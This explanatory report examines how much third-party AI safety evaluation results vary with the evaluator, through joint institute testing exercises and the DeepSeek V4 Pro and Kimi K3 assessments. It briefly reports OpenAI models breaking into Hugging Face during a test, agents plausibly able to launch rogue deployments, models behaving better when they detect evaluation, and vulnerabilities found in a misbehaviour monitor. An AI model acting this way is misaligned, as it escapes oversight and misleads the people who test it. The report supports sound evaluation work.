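# How much third-party AI safety evaluation results depend on who does the evaluating

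## Third-party evaluators, and how to measure the difference between them

In a third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), an organization other than the company that built a model tests or reviews it. These evaluations mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent their misuse. Developers and governments use the findings when deciding what to release and what to regulate.

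The result of a third-party safety evaluation depends partly on the model and partly on who tested it. Evaluator variance is the spread in results caused by differences between evaluators when the model and the question stay the same. A decision-maker can treat one evaluator's result as a fact about the model if this variance is small. If it is large, a model that narrowly fails one team's test might have passed another's, so the choice of evaluator can affect the decision.

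### Who tests frontier models, and who uses the results

Governments run some of the testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside government, the nonprofit METR studies how much AI models can do without human help, SecureBio works on biological risk, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Commercial firms also evaluate AI systems for clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many. The field is small, and the same organisations appear repeatedly. METR alone has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

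Until the autumn of 2026, these evaluators mostly worked from outside the developers' companies. Testers often shared a single connection to a model, with a cap on use, and some had days for work that had once been given weeks (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Then OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, and several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR now has "employee-like access" there. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access at OpenAI is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that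 none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The most familiar result of this work is a capability score, such as the share of tasks a model completes. The catalogue that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published that September. Red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully, produces a list of weaknesses or a rate of successful attacks. In one exercise, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

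Other products are written judgments. Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage, and its findings appear in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. METR reviews developers' risk reports and has also written its own, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. Such judgments are harder to compare than scores, because the difference between one team's "plausibly" and another team's "unlikely" can't be calculated by subtraction.

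Developers are the first to use the results. Under their safety frameworks, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models at or near such a threshold. Evaluator variance also matters most there, because a difference of a few points can change whether the model needs the extra safeguards.

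In September 2026, six developers signed a White House accord under which an external auditor will check each company's internal controls and a board committee will evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

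An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice must already give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). But the UK's AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

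### Why two evaluators disagree

Two teams can report different results for the same model and both be right if they tested different things. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can output from tests of what a person can do with the output. If a model answers expert questions about viruses correctly but gives a would-be attacker little that a search engine would not, the first kind of test would show a high capability and the second a small effect.

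OpenAI's pilot has the same structure. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Because they are investigating different questions, Apollo could report little concern and Transluce serious concern without contradicting each other.

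Evaluators may also disagree because of a mistake. For example, a scoring script might mark correct answers as wrong, or a team might count a tool crash as the model's failure. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication often exposes subtle problems in the original testing, including implementation errors.

Or both teams may have made different but defensible choices. Evaluators have to decide how long the model may work on a task, how many attempts it gets, how to word the instructions and whether a nearly complete attack counts as a success. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic described an "enormous number of degrees of freedom" in designing test scenarios, according to VentureBeat. Evaluators also choose any human testers, and that choice can affect the results more than the model being tested does. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning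 in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

Evaluator variance consists of mistakes and differences of judgment. It excludes differences that arise because evaluators were answering different questions, which a clearer brief resolves. Checking can catch mistakes, but defensible differences of judgment can't be corrected, so evaluators can only adopt a common rule or average their results. Unequal access makes these causes harder to separate. A team given three weeks of access and a team given three days will probably reach different results, but the developer who set those terms caused much of that gap.

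### Errors that all evaluators share

Evaluators who agree closely may still all be wrong, so their agreement is evidence only that evaluator variance is small. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use, every team will see the better behaviour, and their reassuring reports will all be wrong in the same way.

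Proxies carry the same danger, because a proxy that misleads one team may mislead all of them. For example, evaluators don't carry out an attack to test how useful a model is to bioterrorists, so they measure biological knowledge or planning time instead. Evaluators who share a background, or who are paid by the company they test, could also all err in the same direction. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too closely tied to the top companies, while METR says that it takes no funding from frontier labs.

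Statisticians keep the two kinds of error apart with a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of tasks is 60%. Three evaluators who report 39%, 40% and 41% agree closely, but all are about 20 points too low. Three others who report 50%, 60% and 70% disagree much more, but their average is correct. Comparing the first three results with one another would not reveal their shared error. Finding it requires a reference from outside the group, such as a flaw that someone planted in advance or the model's later behaviour in the world.

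### Splitting the spread into parts

Evaluator variance has components of its own. For a numerical score the standard breakdown is

score = true value + evaluator level + evaluator-by-case pattern + occasion error

An evaluator's level is how far its results sit above or below its peers' on average, across everything it tests. A team with better software for running models will tend to get higher scores from all of them. The pattern term is how far an evaluator departs from its own usual level on particular cases. For example, a team of network-security specialists may get unusually high scores from a model that is good at hacking, but not from other models. Occasion error is the difference between an evaluator's results when it repeats the same test at another time. Models contribute to it because they give varying answers to the same prompt. People contribute too, and CSET lists a tester's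 mood on the day among the influences on red teaming. Any bias that all evaluators share is counted in the "true value" term, because comparing evaluators with one another cannot separate the two.

If the level, pattern and occasion terms are independent of one another, their variances add:

variance between evaluators on one model = level variance + pattern variance + occasion variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. Because of the squaring, large components account for a disproportionate share of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test scored out of 100 has standard deviations of 4 points for level, 5 for pattern and 3 for occasion. The variances are 16, 25 and 9, which sum to 50, so the overall standard deviation is about 7.1. If joint training gave every evaluator exactly the same overall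 strictness, the variance would fall to 34 and the standard deviation only to about 5.8.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized this breakdown in *Noise* (2021), their book on unwanted variation in professional judgment. One example is a survey in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences for a single offender had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Differences in the judges' general severity contributed 2.4 years, and differences in how particular judges reacted to particular cases contributed another 2.4. (The squares add: 5.8 + 5.8 = 11.6, or 3.4 squared.) Each judge saw each case only once, so the second figure combines a judge's lasting tendencies with whatever influenced the judge that day. To separate pattern from occasion, the same evaluator has to judge the same case twice.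 This is easy with an automated test but harder with a human red-teamer, who remembers what worked the first time.

Testing laboratories have long used a related scheme, set out in the international standard ISO 5725. Repeatability is how closely one laboratory's results agree when the same staff repeat a test on identical material with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely different laboratories' results agree on identical material. In the terms above, repeatability reflects occasion error alone, and reproducibility reflects the whole sum. Laboratories express each as a limit, roughly 2.8 standard deviations, that the difference between two results should exceed only about one time in 20. With the invented figures, the repeatability limit is about 8 points and the reproducibility limit about 20. An evaluator that ran its test twice and saw a shift of 5 points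 might reasonably call the result stable, but an equally careful evaluator could get a result 15 points away.

AI evaluators often use "replication" to mean something between the two. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors re-running a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring methods. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it keeps fixed most of the choices that competent teams make differently. A successful replication is therefore weak evidence about what a team working from scratch would find.

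### Agreement on pass and fail

Many findings are verdicts, such as whether a safeguard held, rather than scores. For these, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two evaluators reach the same verdict. It overstates how well they agree when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 responses from a model, marking harmful ones "fail".

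| | Evaluator B: pass | Evaluator B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A: pass | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Evaluator A: fail | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The evaluators agreed on 93 of 100 responses, but of the eight that at least one of them failed, they agreed on only one.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that would arise if each evaluator kept the same totals but handed out verdicts at random. By chance both would pass a response 91.2% of the time (0.95 × 0.96) and both would fail it 0.2% of the time (0.05 × 0.04), which makes 91.4% in all. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

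kappa = (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If about half the responses had been failures, the same 93% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.86.

That sensitivity also makes comparing kappas from test sets with different failure rates risky, because a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when failures are rare. The full table is more informative than either summary. For safety work, the seven split verdicts deserve the closest look, because each is either a harmful response that one evaluator missed or a false alarm. Like any other measure of agreement, kappa doesn't detect bias that the evaluators share, and some of the 92 responses that both passed may be harmful.

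### Several evaluators, one object

The best evidence for these calculations comes from several evaluators who test the same model without knowing one another's results. If each team tests a different model, a gap between their scores may come from differences between the models, and if the second team has read the first team's report, their agreement is partly due to that influence. The number of evaluators needed depends on which component of variance is being estimated.

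Little evidence of this kind exists for AI. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous work on frontier models and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Replication may also require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get. Because so few evaluators are available, a developer has good reason to assign them to different topics, as OpenAI has largely done in its pilot. Evaluators' access also still depends on developers' goodwill, and as Chan told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side."

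In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It urged developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. This would make more disagreements public, but if each organisation covers a different risk, many of those disagreements will arise because the organisations are answering different questions.

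Public inspection has produced far more usable data. A health or building department employs many inspectors, sends them out year after year and has them apply one written code. Some agencies and researchers have deliberately sent two or more inspectors to the same premises. Even without such repeat inspections, the records can help if inspectors are assigned more or less at random. Their caseloads should then be about equally bad on average, so an inspector who cites twice as many violations as colleagues is probably stricter or more thorough. This method recovers differences of level but not the pattern term for a particular restaurant, which takes at least two inspectors in the same kitchen, and kitchens change between visits. AI evaluators can avoid that last problem because a developer can freeze one version of a model and give every team an identical copy.

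## Three government institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the UK AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the same public tests on the same model and compared their scores. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The institutes were leading a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of government testing bodies. The scores appear in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

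The pilot examined testing methods rather than whether Llama was dangerous, so the institutes used well-known tests on which strong models already scored close to the maximum. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. A third test covered 14 languages, but only the US institute ran it. The teams met every week, so their work was not fully independent.

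### GSM8K: a gap that debugging mostly closed

All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. Even so, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. A parser is the script that picks the final answer out of the model's text, and one written to match "18" might reject "18 dollars". A token limit caps the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model may write. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning never gives an answer. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

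| Institute | GSM8K at first (%) | GSM8K after debugging (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | SQuAD 2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written-out reasoning, detailed instructions |

Debugging cut the gap between the highest and lowest scores by 75%, from 6.5 points to 1.6, and the standard deviation from 3.4 points to 0.9. Singapore's correction changed its score by the equivalent of about 83 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

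Afterwards the US and Singapore differed by only about three problems, while the UK was about 21 problems behind the US. The UK had used different worked examples, which may explain the remaining gap, but with three teams it is hard to rule out other causes. The gap looks small partly because both scores are near the 100% maximum. The UK run got 5.2% of the problems wrong and the US run 3.6%, so the UK recorded over 40% more failures from the same model.

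Singapore's first score, 89.9%, was plausible enough that a team working alone could easily have published it without suspecting a faulty script. The other institutes' higher scores gave the teams a reason to investigate, and the shared logs let them find the cause.

### SQuAD 2.0: a gap that came from choices

On SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples. The US gave no examples but had the model reason in writing, and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the test. The F1 score is higher when an answer includes the right words and lower when it adds wrong ones. The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7.

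None of these scores is a mistake, so debugging could not make them agree. The US prompt suits an evaluator who wants to measure the model's best performance, and the UK prompt is closer to what a casual user would type. The network concluded that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. A more precise brief would therefore have narrowed the gap, but probably not closed it, because two teams that both want the model's best performance still have to decide when to stop tuning.

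The 9.4-point gap shows how much the choice between reasonable prompts can change a score. The three teams' scores might have differed by more or less than this if each team had followed its usual practice.

### What the error margins leave out

The US and UK published their scores with margins such as "± 0.3" but did not label them. They could be standard errors, which measure the typical size of a random error, or 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. The standard error of a percentage score depends only on the score *p* and the number of questions *n*:

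standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The published margins are almost certainly single standard errors. For the US result on GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 points, which matches the published margin. The same formula gives the UK's published margin of 0.6. SQuAD 2.0 has 11,873 questions in its public evaluation set, and the formula, which is only approximate for an F1 score, gives the published margins of 0.3 for the US and 0.4 for the UK.

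The US and UK scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed by 9.4 points, nearly 19 times the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.5 points (√(0.3² + 0.4²)). On GSM8K after debugging, the scores differed by 1.6 points, only about two standard errors. This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both teams used the same questions and a hard question would tend to lower both scores.

The margins don't include evaluator variance because the formula estimates only how much a score would change if the same team, with the same prompt, parser and token limit, used another set of similar questions. For Singapore's first GSM8K result of 89.9%, the formula would have given a margin of 0.8 points, but the corrected score differed from that result by more than seven times the margin. Using four times as many questions would have halved the margins on SQuAD 2.0 without removing the differences caused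 by the prompts.

A margin that included differences between teams would be much wider. The three SQuAD 2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times either published margin, but three scores are too few to estimate the true standard deviation precisely. If teams' scores follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 30 points.

Because the pilot tested only one model, it also could not show whether an institute tends to report higher or lower scores than the others in general or did so only for that model. The teams ranked in the same order on both tests, with the US first, Singapore second and the UK third. This is only weak evidence of a stable difference between them, because two random rankings of three teams match one time in six, and on SQuAD 2.0 the teams had deliberately tested in different ways.

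The institutes concluded that evaluators could register their methods before testing and report a range of scores across several prompting strategies instead of a single number.

### February 2025: agreeing the set-up first

In its next exercise, the network tried to prevent such differences. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests, and members agreed on all the prompts in advance. The agreement saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It also meant the tests could not show how much members would have differed without it.

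The larger part of the exercise tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The network's summary does not compare their scores with Singapore's, and such a comparison would have measured the effect of the computing environment more than the effect of a team's choices.

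The institutes all used the same set-up, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about grading. A judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) marked each response as acceptable or not, and native speakers at the institutes then did the same. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about disabling copyright protection that the model answered similarly in English and French. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to help a wrongdoer, but the French annotator did not. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed substantially on several responses, and some changed their verdicts on a second reading. These are pattern and occasion differences, although the Korean team did not quantify them.

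The judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. Each institute annotated its own languages, so these figures can't show whether the judge was worse at Japanese or the Japanese annotators were stricter.

Japan's detailed results for one set of 400 prompts do show what kind of error the judge made.

| | First model | Second model |
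|---|---|---|
| Responses humans rejected | 81 | 30 |
| Responses the judge rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Judge's detection rate | 51% | 37% |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge's only errors were accepting responses that the humans had rejected. It agreed with the humans more often on the second model, but only because that model gave fewer unacceptable answers. The judge caught a smaller share of those answers than it had with the first model, and kappa was lower.

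The annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model while they worked. Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered a decision after reading the judge's output. Seeing the verdicts probably made the humans agree with the judge more often, in which case the disagreement rates are too low. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future.

### July 2025: judging AI agents

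The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others could lead the agent to leak private information. Human annotators and two judge models assessed whether the agent had behaved safely.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, averaged across languages, one judge model disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. Both judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin both were stricter. In some cases, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it because it had started, while a judge passed it because it had not finished.

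This comparison was not blind either. In response to complaints about the earlier exercise, Singapore moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet but left them available for reference (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

The results also depended on which cases were counted. Annotators could mark a case "not applicable", for example when a technical fault stopped the agent, and the main calculation left those cases out. Some annotators used the label readily, while others forced a pass or a fail. The main report gives one judge's disagreement with humans as 15% to 36%, depending on the language. But Australia's section on Mandarin gives 34% for fraud and 52% for leaks, which average well above that range. Australia seems to have counted the "not applicable" cases.

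The national sections also allow a rough check on the human annotators. Australia and Japan both reviewed Singapore's grading of the English transcripts, and their pass rates match to within about one task in nine of the ten combinations of agent and task type. The exception is one agent's handling of 25 ordinary requests that carried a hidden privacy risk, where Australia reported a pass rate of 12% (three tasks) and Japan reported 28% (seven). Australia attributed the low rate mainly to tool failures, so the teams may have differed over how to count runs that broke down. Both teams started from Singapore's verdicts, which weakens the close match elsewhere as evidence that annotators agree.

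### July 2025: cybersecurity

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity part on two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and InterCode, which has 79 mostly easier ones. The institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools and a fixed temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then changed different settings one at a time.

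Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the agent's main tools lowered scores somewhat, but the agents usually found a workaround, and Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from removing a tool or changing the prompt. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

This is weaker reassurance than it first appears. On Cybench the models solved only about 8% to 10% of tasks, so a worse set-up could not have lowered their scores much. On InterCode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one reworded prompt, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with another. The test was too small to rule out a real effect of that size, which could matter near a safety threshold.

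Temperature was the exception. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% of its starting value, while Model F's changed little. (UK AISI's summary and the report's key findings name Model F as the sensitive one, but the detailed analysis identifies Model E in several places.) Model F's score probably changed little because the model ran with two further settings that limit randomness. Evaluators who use the same temperature could therefore still be running different tests if their other settings differ.

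Repeated attempts showed occasion error directly. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 45. If an evaluator tried each task only once, a second try would reverse many of the individual results but change the average over all tasks much less. The uncertainty in the average fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

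The exercise also revealed an error that would affect every team using the benchmark. One InterCode task required the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More broadly, a keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

The exercise gives little evidence about how much the three institutes themselves differed. The main statistical analysis included terms for the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but not for the institute that ran the test. Different institutes also varied different settings, so a difference caused by an institute's own practices could look like the effect of a setting.

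### How many institutes really ran the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published records of all three exercises. They found that three of the network's ten members ran models in the pilot, four in the second exercise and six in the third. Eight members ran models at least once, and the other two, Kenya and Canada, have no documented runs. The leading institutes always ran the main tests, while members that ran no models mostly translated, annotated or analysed. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but according to the records, Singapore ran them. The number of participants therefore overstates the number of independent measurements, and the 2024 pilot is the only one of the three exercises in which several institutes published separate scores from their own set-ups.

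Even the pilot is a limited guide to safety evaluations. Its tests had fixed questions and known answers, so the teams could differ only in how they prompted the model and processed its output. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities may also have to design the tasks, build the tools and recruit human experts. Results from those tests are therefore likely to vary more between evaluators, but none of the three exercises measured this.

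Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed a best-practice document for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for more guidance, especially on testing agents, but mentions no new joint test.

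## How the evaluator's budget, tools and scoring move a capability estimate

Without a new joint exercise, the nearest substitute is to compare separate tests of the same model. In spring 2026, several organisations tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their estimates of how far it lagged behind the best models ranged from about two months to about eight.

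CAISI gave the longest overall lag, putting V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested only hacking skills. On short tasks it found V4 Pro level with a model released five months earlier, and it found a bigger lag on a long simulated attack.

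The evaluators also disagreed about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. UK AISI found that open-weight models were catching up in cyber skills. They trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, while the best recent ones trailed by 4 to 7 months.

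### How CAISI and UK AISI measured the lag

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and committed to the set before seeing the results. Two were kept from the public, so their questions are unlikely to have been in V4 Pro's training data. These were the "semi-private" part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in another programming language.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
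|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 |
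| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 |

To turn these scores into one number, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

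A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures, then rescales capability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

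The method can place models on one scale even when they did not all take the same tests. V4 Pro took only part of the cyber benchmark, for example, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score from the formula. But the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and clearly lost on abstract reasoning, so its single number depends heavily on how much of each the evaluator includes.

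CAISI published a margin of 28 points either way for V4 Pro. GPT-5 performed at about V4 Pro's level, and Opus 4.6, released about six months later, scored roughly 200 points higher, so a month of progress corresponds to about 33 points. The margin is therefore equivalent to less than a month of progress. Using DeepSeek's benchmarks instead of CAISI's changed the estimate by about six months.

UK AISI instead gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and looked for the closed model with the most similar success rate. It also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro didn't get as far in that attack as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag there was more than seven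 months. The upper end of UK AISI's "4 to 7 months" comes from another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. UK AISI treats results from the simulated network as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

### Scope, measurement and weighting

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records also vary with who does the rating. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies, whose scores for the same companies had an average correlation of only 0.54. Differences in how the agencies assessed the same attribute (measurement) accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in which attributes they included (scope) accounted for 38%, and differences in how much each attribute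 counted towards the total (weighting) accounted for 6%.

The choice of benchmarks seems to have mattered most for V4 Pro. CAISI says V4 Pro did worse on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. On the other six, V4 Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%. An evaluator who ran only those six would have agreed with DeepSeek that the models were about equal.

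One possible reason is that public test questions were in V4 Pro's training data and raised its scores. Another is that V4 Pro is weaker at the skills the three tests cover. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on a public hacking platform.

Weighting made a smaller difference. CAISI weights its five domains equally, which puts V4 Pro's average score 7.7 points below Opus 4.6's. If each benchmark counted equally instead, mathematics would count three times and the gap would shrink to 4.8 points.

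Aggregation may also help explain the dispute about the trend. Suppose the leading US model moves from 60% to 95% on some test while the leading Chinese model moves from 50% to 85%. The gap stays at 10 percentage points. On an odds scale like CAISI's, the gap widens, because the US model's odds of success rise from 1.5 times the Chinese model's to 3.4 times. Two honest analysts could therefore draw different conclusions from the same results. But CAISI and Artificial Analysis also used different benchmarks, so the scale may explain only part of their disagreement.

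Measurement is harder to check because two bodies have to run the same benchmark. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, which suggests that measurement differences were small there. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, CAISI says its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and token budget. This is a difference of level, in the terms used earlier.

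One model is too few to calculate shares like those for ESG ratings. Calculating them would require several evaluators to each publish itemised results for many models. The measurement share would probably be larger for dangerous-capability tests than for these benchmarks, most of which have a fixed answer key.

UK AISI evaluated only hacking, so some of the difference in scope is not evaluator variance. On hacking, UK AISI and CAISI both placed V4 Pro below Opus 4.6. DeepSeek and CAISI both assessed the model's general capability but reached different answers because they chose different benchmarks.

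### Kimi K3: one assessment from two institutes

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published one set of results, which avoids a public disagreement but leaves readers unable to see how much separate results would have differed.

The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. They placed it on their chart of cyber capability using a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. They placed the other models using many more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval to reflect this difference. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but probably not for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the one skill ExploitBench measures.

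The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. On average it reached step 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In one run, it completed the whole attack. An evaluator could therefore report that Kimi K3 gets about halfway or that it can attack a small, weakly defended network unaided, depending on whether they report the average or the best run.

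The number of attempts strongly affects whether an evaluator sees a rare success. If Kimi K3's true completion rate is 10%, a team that ran the same test ten times would have about a 35% chance of seeing no completions, and could then truthfully report that the model never finished. For a team that ran it five times, the chance would be about 59%.

### Token budget

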